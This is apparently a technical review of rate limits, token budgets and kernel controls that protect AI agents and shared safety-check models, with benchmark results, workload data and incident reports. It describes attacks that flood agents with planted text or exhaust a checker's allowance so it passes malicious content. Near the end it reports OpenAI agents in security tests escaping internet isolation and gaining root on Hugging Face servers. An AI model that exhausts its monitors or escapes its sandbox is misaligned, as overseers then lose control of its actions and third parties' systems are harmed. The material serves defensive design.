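The tests used 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a standard set of simulated customer-service jobs in areas such as airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. The agents ran on two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent received the same task graph but no budgets, gateway or recovery.

Without an attack, the defence made little difference overall. With Qwen, the defended and undefended agents both completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek, the defended agent completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the undefended agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. In single areas, the change in success rate ranged from a drop of five percentage points to a gain of ten in the airline area, where ten points is only two tasks.

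The table shows the Qwen results at the strongest level of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Change in success rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| 128 KiB of planted text, up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

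The defended agent's consumption stayed within 15 to 18% of normal in all three cases, while the padded tool result made the undefended agent use five times its normal amount. The pattern was similar for DeepSeek, which used about 720,000 tokens on the padded result without the defence and 186,000 with it. However, at the strongest levels of the planted-text and timeout attacks, the defended DeepSeek agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one.

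This is good evidence that the system contains these attacks, but weaker evidence for the budgets themselves. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a flat token cap or a simple limit on the size of tool results, and the latter might have stopped the most expensive attack on its own. The attacks were also fixed in advance. The loop attack returned only four false errors, but an attacker who controls a tool can return errors for as long as the agent keeps calling it. Nobody tried to make the agent use its entire budget. The paper does not give the ceilings, so it is unclear how much an attacker could cost the operator on one task.

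The calibration procedure counts a failed training task as needing an infinite budget, and it produces no estimate if more than about one task in twenty fails. The undefended Qwen agent failed 24% of the test tasks, and 55% of those in banking. Presumably Chen and colleagues repeated or selected the training runs, but they do not explain how. Their formula also requires at least 19 training tasks, but the smallest area, which supplied three of the 127 test tasks, had only three training tasks.

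### Spending the victim's budget

A hard ceiling limits total work, but an attacker can stop the task by using up the budget before the agent finishes. Chen and colleagues switched off only one part separately, the recovery pool, and the results show how much this matters. The figures are success rates with Qwen, averaged over all levels of each attack.

| Attack | Budgets without recovery | Budgets with recovery |
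|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 21% | 58% |
| Padded tool result | 23% | 64% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% |

The undefended agent still completed 57% of its tasks under the strongest planted-text attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the work would therefore do better against an agent with strict budgets and no recovery than against one with no budgets. Recovery restored most of the loss and used 19 to 39% of the pool. But it allows only three attempts per task, so an attacker who can keep causing interruptions could probably still stop the work. The ceiling also applies to each task separately, so if poisoned data reaches a thousand tasks, the operator can lose a thousand budgets.

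Zhang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which a budget limits how much an attack can add to the bill, but the attacked session loses work. They tested four limits that the host applies before each new model call: the conversation's length, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and total spending. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. They also built seven sequences to test individual limits, most designed to avoid the growth check. These cost at most $0.105 before a limit stopped them, slightly over the $0.10 spending threshold, because that threshold acts only after a call has crossed it.

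The limits interfered more with legitimate work. One that allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 of the legitimate 8-to-12-step workflows that Zhang and colleagues tried. Applying that limit only when the conversation was growing suspiciously fast removed the interruptions and still stopped all 41 attacks.

They then ran 24 other workflows on one model, Mistral Small 4, with only the spending limit switched on. With a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent finished 13 workflows and was cut off in nine. With a cap that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the host verified milestones, it finished 22 and was never cut off. The average cost was $0.099 with the fixed cap and $0.113 with the rising one. An attacker can't raise the cap by having a tool report progress, because only the host can confirm a milestone. However, someone must define the milestones beforehand,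 which again requires knowing the task.

Capping the safety check's tokens causes a more serious problem, because an attacker can exploit the cap. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou and colleagues found that an attack could use up the checking model's token allowance, after which the check passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. With a 30-second limit that blocked actions by default when time ran out, the check blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of ten tasks, down from five. Charging safety checks to the task's budget would not avoid this, because longer checks would leave less for the task.

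### Agents without a task graph

A customer-service company can list the steps of a refund in advance, but nobody can do so for an instruction such as "find out why the build is failing". A coding agent would therefore need one budget for the whole task instead of one for each verified step.

Choosing a limit on total work is difficult. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. Token use differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same problem, although on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models also predicted their own usage badly, with a correlation of at most 0.39 between predicted and actual usage, and all of them guessed too low.

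*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), however, reports that predicting the distribution of costs takes little compute, even though the cost of a single prompt varies widely between runs. An operator could use this distribution to set a budget that covers, say, 99% of honest runs. But an attacker could then raise an ordinary task's cost to that budget without triggering the limit.

Cutting off the most expensive runs may do less harm than it seems. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy often peaked at a moderate cost, and that expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

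In a trial with no attacker, Ye and Tan tested limits on 70 programming problems with a pair of agents, one writing code and one reviewing it. They compared a version with a 50,000-token budget and at most three rounds of revision to one with no token budget and up to six rounds. The tighter limits cut average usage from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Success fell from 60% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few problems. The average was far below the budget, so the limit on rounds and the instructions to economise probably caused most of the reduction.

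### Many tasks on one model

A token budget on each task does not protect a model that many tasks share. The prototype engine in Son's kernel processes about 12.7 tokens per second, so one task that used 200,000 tokens, a little more than the normal amount in Chen and colleagues' tests, would occupy it for over four hours. A hundred tasks could each stay within a 200,000-token budget and together block every safety check for weeks.

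Agent libOS charges each call to the process that made it and to every process above it, so starting a helper agent doesn't add to the budget. But this doesn't limit the combined calls of separate users' tasks unless the operator gives them a common parent process.

The shared model needs a limit on work in progress. In *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, Cunningham (2026) gives each customer an allocation of tokens per second, memory and simultaneous requests. Before a request runs, the gateway checks whether its input plus its longest permitted answer fits within the customer's remaining allocation. This resembles reservation, but it protects the model's current capacity rather than a total. When the model is full, the gateway refuses low-priority requests and asks those callers to retry later.

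Cunningham tested this on a server that could handle 16 requests at once, with demand for 22. For customers with guaranteed shares, 99% of requests received their first token within 1.2 seconds. Without admission control, that time rose above 19 seconds. The test used short requests and no hostile customers, and it did not compare the design with an ordinary rate limit. The design should still help against a hijacked agent, since a customer with six guaranteed places can't take a seventh from someone else's share. A model that performs safety checks alongside other work would need its own guaranteed share, or the agents' text generation could crowd out the checks.

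## Measurements of agent workloads, and how to size a limit

A limit has to be high enough for honest agents to do their work. Some studies of honest agents recorded the memory and processor time that the agents' tools use on a machine, and others logged the calls that agents make to tools and models. The memory and processor measurements are more detailed, and they show why a single fixed cap fits agents badly.

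### What coding agents do to a machine

Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on problems from real software projects. They recorded 144 runs, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, and a monitor sampled its memory and processor use every second.

The software around the model used a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory. Tests and package installations raised memory use to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, which worked on a medical imaging library, memory averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060, or 15.4 times the average. With Haiku, tool calls took 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the large spikes.

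A fixed memory cap handles spikes in an agent's memory use badly at any setting. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a cap at the peak wastes over 90% of the memory it sets aside. A cap at the average makes the kernel kill the process during a spike, and the agent then loses the conversation it has built up.

Past runs are a poor guide to the next one. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. The longest run took 1.8 times as long as the shortest. These timings cover only one task, but peak memory also varied 20-fold between tasks.

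Running the same test several times in a row took up 7.4% of the agents' running time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM. A limiter that detects repetition, such as Fernandez's gateway, can misclassify this ordinary behavior as a flood.

*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) extended these measurements to ten agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop and carries out its tool calls. All ten worked on the same 11 coding tasks. Most had fewer than ten failed tool calls in a typical run, but the median was 118 for MetaGPT and 181.5 for SWE-agent. A circuit breaker that stops an agent after a handful of failures would probably stop these two on most tasks.

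Hong also counted how many programs each framework started per tool call. The median was 117.2 for MetaGPT and 3.0 for CAMEL. An ordinary kernel detects program starts but not tool calls, so the same cap on program starts would allow CAMEL 39 times as many tool calls as MetaGPT. The framework also explained about half of the variation in peak memory between runs, and the task only about 4%, so an operator would do better to set limits by framework than by type of task.

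### A kernel controller that works per tool call

Zheng and colleagues built a controller, AgentCgroup, based on these findings. It uses control groups, the Linux feature that caps the memory and processor time of a group of processes. Each agent has its own group, and a small wrapper around the shell creates a temporary subgroup for every command the agent runs.

Before a call, the agent may declare how much memory it expects to need, for example "high" for a test suite, and the wrapper sets a limit for that command accordingly. If the command exceeds the limit, a program inside the kernel slows its memory requests and can freeze the command if memory pressure continues. The kernel kills the command only as a last resort. If the command is killed or slowed beyond recovery, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to its error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to attempt less.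 The model receives this message as ordinary tool output and can then, for example, run one test file instead of all of them.

To test the kernel part, Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded memory use from one high-priority and two low-priority agent runs at 50 times normal speed. With 1,100 megabytes available for a combined demand of about 1,233, the kernel without the controller killed one of the three runs. With the controller, all three finished, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 megabytes, the controller cut the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority run's memory requests by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

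The result supports limiting memory per tool call. It is weaker evidence about hostile agents, because a recording can't adapt to a limit or look for a way around it. The wrapper catches only commands that go through the shell in the usual way. A hijacked agent that started programs by another route would presumably escape the limit on each call, but not the limit on its whole group. AgentCgroup also doesn't count calls to a model.

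Hong's controller adds a stored profile of each framework's typical behavior. In a similar replay, with demand 10% above the available memory, it cut the protected agent's 95th-percentile delay to between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds, less than half the delay under a fixed division of memory.

The feedback message is the easiest part to apply to rate limits. An honest agent that reads "limit reached, try again in ten seconds" can wait or combine several commands into one. A hostile agent will ignore the message, but its calls will still be blocked because it has no permits.

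### How often honest agents make calls

Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's work into steps, each consisting of one model call and the tool calls it requests. The median step has one tool call and the 99th-percentile step has four. In the median step, the model takes 4.9 seconds and the tools 0.1 seconds. An agent running such steps back to back therefore makes one tool call about every five seconds.

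The average pace is much slower. An average instruction makes about eleven tool calls over 4.3 minutes, or about one every 24 seconds. Most of the difference comes from a few slow tools, since calls longer than a minute make up 4% of all calls but 85% of total tool time.

Production data from Microsoft is similar. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 121 million model calls from four of its services. The median gap between calls in a session was 6 to 10 seconds in all four. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites a median gap near zero for agents, against 2 to 5 seconds for people, but the near-zero figure may leave out the time the model takes to answer.

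These paces are far below some of the limits described earlier. Son's example limits allow 11 calls per second, which is 55 times the pace of one call every five seconds. AgentWall's limit of 30 calls a minute is only two and a half times that pace, and an agent that made four calls per step would exceed the limit.

The amount of work per instruction varies more than the pace. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median instruction needed 2 tool calls, the 90th percentile needed 30, and the 99th percentile needed 113. Microsoft's research agent had a median of 13 model calls per session and a 99th percentile of 160. A limit that suits the typical instruction would therefore hinder a substantial minority of instructions.

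Agents also spend much of their time waiting for people. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed one day of production traffic from three applications. In the coding agent, the median session was working for 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. This pattern suits a token bucket, which refills during the pauses.

Small demands still add up across a service. The second application, which answers questions by searching the web, made 373,678 searches in 141,376 sessions, which is fewer than three per session but an average of 4.3 per second over the whole day. If every search needed a safety check, this application alone would need more than one and a half times the capacity of Son's prototype on average, and even more during busy hours.

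### What providers allow

Commercial providers set limits per organisation, so starting more agents doesn't raise a customer's total. Anthropic's Scale tier allows 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, about three times as many requests and eight times as many tokens as the Start tier.

A per-minute limit may not allow a full minute's calls at once. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. An agent that sent four calls together could then have three refused, even if it made no other calls that minute.

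Anthropic has separate limits for Managed Agents, a service in which it hosts the agents. An organisation may make 300 requests a minute to create things such as agents and sessions, and 1,200 to read them. The limit on create requests in effect caps new identities, but it still allows 18,000 an hour.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict sudden growth in usage. Anthropic's "ramp limit" lets an organisation exceed its highest recent usage per minute by only a fixed step, so a sharp rise can lead to refusals even when usage is well below the normal limit. The allowance shrinks again after a quiet period. OpenAI's documentation advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing to 10 million takes about an hour and a half.

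A limit on growth would slow a flood that starts abruptly, but a patient attacker could avoid it by building up gradually, as an honest customer does. The limit would also work poorly for a single agent, because an honest agent's call rate also rises sharply when it makes four calls at once after a ten-minute pause. Providers apply these limits to organisations, where the bursts of many agents partly even out.

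OpenAI counts each request against the rate limit as the larger of the request's estimated length and the maximum answer length the customer has set, while Anthropic counts output tokens as the model writes them. Under OpenAI's rule, a safety check that needs only a one-word verdict will use up far more of the limit than necessary unless the customer sets a very low maximum.

OpenAI also counts failed requests towards the limit, so a client that keeps resending can stay locked out. Its documentation warns about retries inside retries. If an application tries a request six times and its library makes three attempts each time, one request becomes 18.

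### Limits that adjust themselves

A fixed limit assumes that capacity stays the same, but an AI component's capacity varies. An adaptive limit follows it by trial and error.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatically adjusted limit on how many requests may be in progress at once. The limit is part of Nvidia's software for generating synthetic data, which sends many requests to model services. When a service refuses a request for exceeding its rate limit, the software waits for the time the service specifies and cuts its own limit by a set factor. After a run of successes, it raises the limit by a small fixed amount, up to a ceiling set by the operator.

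Suppose the ceiling is 32 requests, a refusal halves the limit and each run of successes adds one. A single refusal at the ceiling cuts the limit to 16, and the software needs 16 successful runs to get back to 32. The limit is designed to fall faster than it rises. When a service is overloaded, every extra request lengthens the queue, so a client should back off quickly. When the service has recovered, nobody knows exactly how much spare capacity it has, so a client should increase its requests in small steps. Greco and colleagues also pass every retry through the limiter, which prevents retries from adding load to a service that is already refusing requests.

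This software relies on clients to limit themselves, which a hostile agent would not do. Honest clients would back off, and the hostile one would take the capacity they gave up. A kernel or gateway would have to run the adaptive limit instead, where agents can't switch it off.

Even there, sharing one limit among agents creates a new weakness. A hijacked agent that provokes a few refusals would cut everyone's allowance, and the slow recovery would prolong the harm. Separate limits per agent avoid this. A compromised AI service could also send false refusals to push the limits down, although it could not push them above the fixed ceiling. The ceiling, which somebody has to choose, is therefore still what protects the service from overload by hostile agents.

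### A worked example

Suppose 20 coding agents share the model in Son's prototype, which takes 358 milliseconds per check and so can do 2.8 checks per second. Every tool call needs one check, and each agent has one token bucket for all its tools. The operator must choose the refill rate *r* and the bucket size *b*.

In Zhu and colleagues' figures, a busy agent makes one call every five seconds, and nine out of ten instructions need at most 30 calls. The operator decides to let those instructions through without delay. At the busy pace, 30 calls take 29 × 5 = 145 seconds from the first to the last. Assuming this pace is demanding, because the average pace is almost five times slower.

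Capacity then determines the refill rate *r*. If each agent gets one permit every ten seconds, the 20 agents can together make two calls per second in the long run, which is 72% of capacity and leaves some room for waits caused by random arrivals.

The bucket has to cover the difference. During the 145 seconds, 14.5 new permits arrive, and the agent needs 30. The bucket must therefore hold at least 15.5 at the start, so *b* = 16. More generally, an agent that makes *n* calls over *L* seconds at an even pace needs

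*b* ≥ *n* − *r·L*.

The last step is to check the combined load from all agents. If all 20 emptied full buckets at the same moment, they would send 320 checks, and the last would wait just under two minutes. The queue would then shrink, because the buckets together refill more slowly than the model can run checks. A single hostile agent can delay the others by about six seconds at first, and afterwards takes under 4% of the model's time.

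The table compares this choice with two simpler ones. The first sizes the limit to the peak, allowing four calls (the 99th-percentile step) every five seconds. The second sizes it to the average, allowing one call every 24 seconds. The times for honest instructions assume that the gateway holds any call over the limit until a permit is available, and that the model has no queue.

| | Sized to the peak | Sized to the average | Sized as above |
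|---|---|---|---|
| Refill rate per agent | 4 permits every 5 seconds | 1 every 24 seconds | 1 every 10 seconds |
| Bucket size | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Load if all 20 agents use their full allowance | 5.7 times capacity | 30% of capacity | 72% of capacity |
| Longest queue that the agents can create | Grows without end; over 5 minutes after the first minute | 7 seconds | Just under 2 minutes |
| Honest instruction with 30 calls (2.4 minutes without a limit) | No delay | About 12 minutes | No delay |
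| Honest instruction with 113 calls (9.3 minutes without a limit) | No delay | About 45 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The limit sized to the peak never delays an honest agent, but four hostile agents can still overload the model. The limit sized to the average fully protects the model, but it makes an ordinary long instruction take five times as long. If the gateway refused calls instead of holding them, the agent would also need a model call to react to each refusal.

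The third option still slows one instruction in ten. Like the limits discussed earlier, it also lets retry loops through. If each test takes five seconds and the model takes another five, the loop makes one call every ten seconds, which is exactly the refill rate.

This calculation depends on each check taking 358 milliseconds. At 2.6 seconds per check, the average that Son measured inside the kernel, 20 honest agents working at the average pace would need more than twice the model's capacity. The model could serve only about nine such agents. No choice of *r* and *b* can fix that, so the operator would have to buy a faster model or check fewer calls.

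Realistic checks may also be longer than Son's. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* describes a production coding agent whose model calls for side tasks, such as safety checks and loop detection, read about 2,400 tokens each on average. Son's kernel engine would need over three minutes to read that much. The coding agent made only about one such call for every 13 sessions, so its designers had evidently not put a model in front of every tool call.

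Published figures are a starting point at best. Greco and colleagues recommend first running a few representative jobs and recording speed, delays, retries and refusals. They also warn against assuming throughput grows in proportion to the number of jobs, especially when the jobs share a model.

### Agents that work in parallel

The example gives each agent its own bucket. Charging helper agents' calls to the agent that started them, as suggested earlier to counter attackers who multiply their agents, would penalise an honest user who works with several agents at once. A main agent and four busy helpers together make one call per second. If they shared a bucket of 16 permits that gained one permit every ten seconds, it would be empty after about 18 seconds, and the group would then run at a tenth of its normal speed.

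To set a shared limit properly, an operator needs to know how many agents honest users run at once and how closely those agents' calls bunch together. No published trace appears to record the tool-call rate of several agents working in parallel under one user or on one machine.

Zhu and colleagues released logs of 4,265 sessions from only 43 developers. The logs include times and anonymised user labels, so someone could work out how often one person's sessions overlapped. Microsoft's data covers far more people, but Arya and colleagues can't release it because of client confidentiality. They plan to publish a program that generates artificial traces with similar statistics. *SMetric* (2026) recorded the arrival time of each model request at two large clusters serving a commercial coding agent, during two peak hours in May 2026. Those requests came from a great many customers, so we can infer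 little from them about the bursts a single machine's kernel would see.

*AgentLogs* (2026) is the largest collection of tool calls, with 28.5 million calls from 635,886 sessions of cloud agents on GitHub, an average of about 45 per session. Each session ran in its own fresh sandbox, so the agents did not compete for permits or for a shared safety model.

An operator could take its own measurements by having the gateway count calls for a few weeks without refusing any, then set the shared limit from the busiest honest groups. The limit would not protect the AI component during those weeks, and any hostile traffic in the logs would raise the resulting limit.

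## Incidents and abuse in deployed systems

None of the incidents found for this report involved a rate limit enforced in a kernel. The limits ran in a provider's service, in a gateway or at the edge of a website's network. Public reports also overrepresent failures, because successful limits rarely make the news and companies that sell limiters have a reason to publicise failures. Incidents can therefore show how a particular limit failed, but not how often limits fail or how many attacks they stop.

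### A stolen key

In February 2026, a company of three developers in Mexico ran up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models in two days. It normally spent about $180 a month. Someone had apparently stolen the company's API key, the secret code Google uses to identify which customer to bill, and used it to generate text and images. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* takes these figures from a Reddit post by one of the developers. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* dates the misuse to February 11 and 12.

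If the spending was steady, the thief spent about $29 a minute. A hard cap of $500 a month, like the one on Anthropic's Start tier, would have ended the spending after about 17 minutes. The controls that Tom's Hardware lists for Google's business customers were weaker. Some customers could set quotas on requests per minute or per day, and others could ask for an alert when spending reached a chosen amount, though an alert alone would not stop the spending. It is unclear whether the company had set up either. A daily quota of ten times the company's usual number of requests would have kept the loss to about $120, but only if the thief's requests cost the same as the company's usual ones.

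A kernel limit on the developers' own computers would have counted none of these calls, because a thief can use a stolen key from any machine. Only Google could see them all. Giving the credentials only to the gateway, as suggested earlier, also works only if they stay secret, and Google's keys often didn't. According to ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys*, Google originally meant the keys only to identify projects for billing, and they gained access to Gemini automatically when a project switched that service on. The security company Quokka found more than 35,000 exposed keys in Android apps. Nobody has established that the Mexican company's key leaked this way.

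### The $1.6 million weekend

A better-known story, SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend*, is probably an illustration and not a real event. It describes a company whose AI service reviewed contracts for $1.58 each. On a Friday evening an agent hit a timeout and began retrying, and by Monday it had processed each of a thousand contracts a thousand times. Every request passed the gateway's checks, including its rate limits.

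The article names no company and cites no source, and the total is the product of three convenient numbers. Its author, Derric Gilling, runs the API management business at WSO2 and heads Moesif, which sells API analytics. Two other sellers then repeated the story as fact. *API Cost Protection*, from the gateway company Zuplo, lists it among incidents that "happened in early 2026". Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026) presents it as something the company learned "the hard way", with the same total but different details. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 60-hour weekend.

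| Version | Calls | Price per call | Total | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD Times | 1,000,000 | $1.58 | $1.58 million | 4.6 per second |
| Fuze | 4,847 | $330 | $1.60 million | One every 45 seconds |

The two versions call for different limits. In the SD Times version, the agent retried each contract only about once every three and a half minutes but worked quickly overall, so a cap of one review per second across all contracts would have cut the bill to about $341,000. In Fuze's version, almost any rate limit would have let the calls through, and only a budget would have helped. Fuze's account has other problems. Fuze says the agent avoided a 50-step cap by varying its queries, but such caps normally count steps whatever they contain. Its proposed fix, a $50 ceiling per call, would have blocked even one legitimate $330 call.

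The failure is plausible. Gilling gives a second example in which an agent sends 127 identical requests and spends $200 at $3.21 a minute. That is about two requests a minute, far below AgentWall's limit of 30 and similar to the slow retry loops in the experiments. But the weekend story is no evidence that such a loop has cost anyone $1.6 million.

### Surveys of runaway spending

Surveys suggest that smaller overruns are common. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of 250 people who manage technology spending, conducted from August 27 to September 5, 2026. All were directors or more senior, at companies in the US, UK and India with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these organisations, 97% had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and 36% had seen one that materially affected their budget or operations. Only 32% had a mechanism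 that automatically stops an agent stuck in a loop, the least used safeguard in the survey.

Cognizant sells a product for controlling AI costs. A company could easily be counted in the 97%, because honest sessions vary widely in cost, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' logs. Even without a fault or attack, a company has a 95% chance that at least one of its first 300 sessions will be among the most expensive 1%. The 36% figure is more informative, although respondents judged for themselves what counted as material. The published results don't compare companies with and without loop breakers, so they don't show whether the breakers worked.

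*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports research by the news site VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises said they could not stop runaway agent spending in real time.

Some companies have limited their AI use. Uber introduced a monthly cap in the summer of 2026, according to ITPro's *Enterprises are being stung by unexpected AI bills*. The payments company Ramp bars the most advanced models from certain tasks that run on a loop overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing, an economist there told IT Brew (*A survival guide for your AI bills*). Neither article reports how many overruns these rules prevented.

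### Thousands of accounts

The clearest real example of an attacker multiplying identities comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using its Claude models' answers to train their own models, a technique known as distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

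- MiniMax, over 13 million exchanges
- Moonshot, over 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, over 150,000

The campaigns averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long they lasted, but even if each account had sent all its requests in a single day, it would have made about one every two minutes. No limit on individual accounts could refuse that without also refusing ordinary customers. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each. Spread over a day, 3,400 exchanges is still fewer than three a minute.

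The developers got this access through commercial services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. As in the earlier calculation, the bound on permitted calls grows with the number of identities, and these identities were evidently easy to replace.

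Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In other cases, request metadata matched the public profiles of a developer's staff. Anthropic has since tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, which attackers exploited most often. These findings support grouping agents by who pays for them, but an attacker could defeat a limit based on payment alone by using a separate payment method for each account.

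The purpose was to copy the model, not to exhaust it, and Anthropic reports no slowdown. An attacker could use the same kind of network to overload a service. The counts are Anthropic's own, and none of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

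### A limiter that made an outage worse

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has published an unusually detailed record of rate limits failing under load. The service answers public queries about Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and has no AI component. Its attackers were scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk, and Wikimedia doesn't say whether AI agents ran them.

Wikimedia's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes what happened after the scrapers arrived on May 7, 2026:

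1. The database became overloaded, and many users' queries timed out.
2. The service's built-in token bucket began refusing requests, including those from Wikimedia's own program that copies new edits into the database.
3. The database fell behind the live site. A separate safeguard detected the delay and slowed down requests to Wikidata itself.

A limiter meant to protect the service blocked a caller the service depended on. An AI component would need an exemption, like the one in Kubernetes, for any program that updates its rules or restarts it after a failure.

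On Friday, May 8, engineers limited the most aggressive callers at the edge of the network, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had identified those callers from a sample of one in 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites, and one scraper did not show up in it. On Monday they examined the query service's full logs, found that scraper and wrote a rule against its signature. Timeouts then returned to normal. A kernel or gateway that counts every call would not miss a caller because of sampling, although it would still need a rule to decide which callers to limit.

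The safeguard against delay also penalised cooperative programs. During an earlier period of heavy load in April, Wikidata slowed down the bots that respect its delay signal, as an engineer explains in Wikimedia's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*. Scrapers that ignore the signal would not have slowed down. Adaptive limits that clients apply to themselves have the same weakness. In a presentation on bot traffic, Wikimedia staff also reported that some crawlers disguise their identity and get around rate limits.

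### Outages blamed on agents

On August 17, 2026, GitHub had an outage lasting seven hours and 47 minutes. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026) reports that the outage began when traffic reached a new peak and a critical component could not scale up. GitHub admitted that it had not expanded some resources early enough, but did not directly blame AI agents.

Agents had added to the load. They drafted 17% of proposed code changes in March and more than 40% in September. Developers and agents together recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved versions of code) in September, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. Each upload of new code can also set off thousands of reads by automated tests and security scans, so a cap on uploads would cover only a small part of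 the work. GitHub responded by adding capacity, including four million processor cores during 2026. The growth probably came mostly from honest users, so a cap on each account that was low enough to reduce the total would have obstructed many of them.

Agents are also easy to blame for disruptions. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* instead attributes them to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

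The same article describes a real incident from July that matters more for kernel limits. During internal security tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They exploited software flaws to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained full administrative control (root access) on one of them. OpenAI said the availability of its service was not affected, and there is no sign that the agents tried to exhaust resources.

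On an ordinary Linux machine, a program with root access can usually change the kernel's settings, including a rate limit, unless an administrator has locked them, which the audit system allows. Agents that spread to dozens of servers would also escape any limit that a single machine's kernel enforces. The argument for enforcing limits in the kernel assumes that the agent can neither change the settings nor spread to other machines.

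### Longer requests to governments

Public services are roughly comparable to a safety model that must read every input it receives. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to people's use of AI. In most cases, ordinary users acting in good faith had a chatbot write their text and submitted it themselves. A few were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations.

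Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50, and both happened in 42. A cap on the number of requests would have done little in the 34 cases where requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Governments added friction in 14 cases. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked some submissions to a public consultation by network address. In 21 cases governments introduced AI tools to help with the extra work, and those tools have to process the same long submissions. Schmitz and colleagues judge that the responses so far appear effective, but the strain was moderate. They recommend digital identity checks, partly because these would let a service enforce per-person limits automatically.

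The dataset probably misses many surges, since it includes only cases that somebody had publicly attributed to AI. It may also overstate the share of cases with longer requests, because officials can often recognise generated text by reading it, while a rise in the number of short online forms looks like any other increase in demand.
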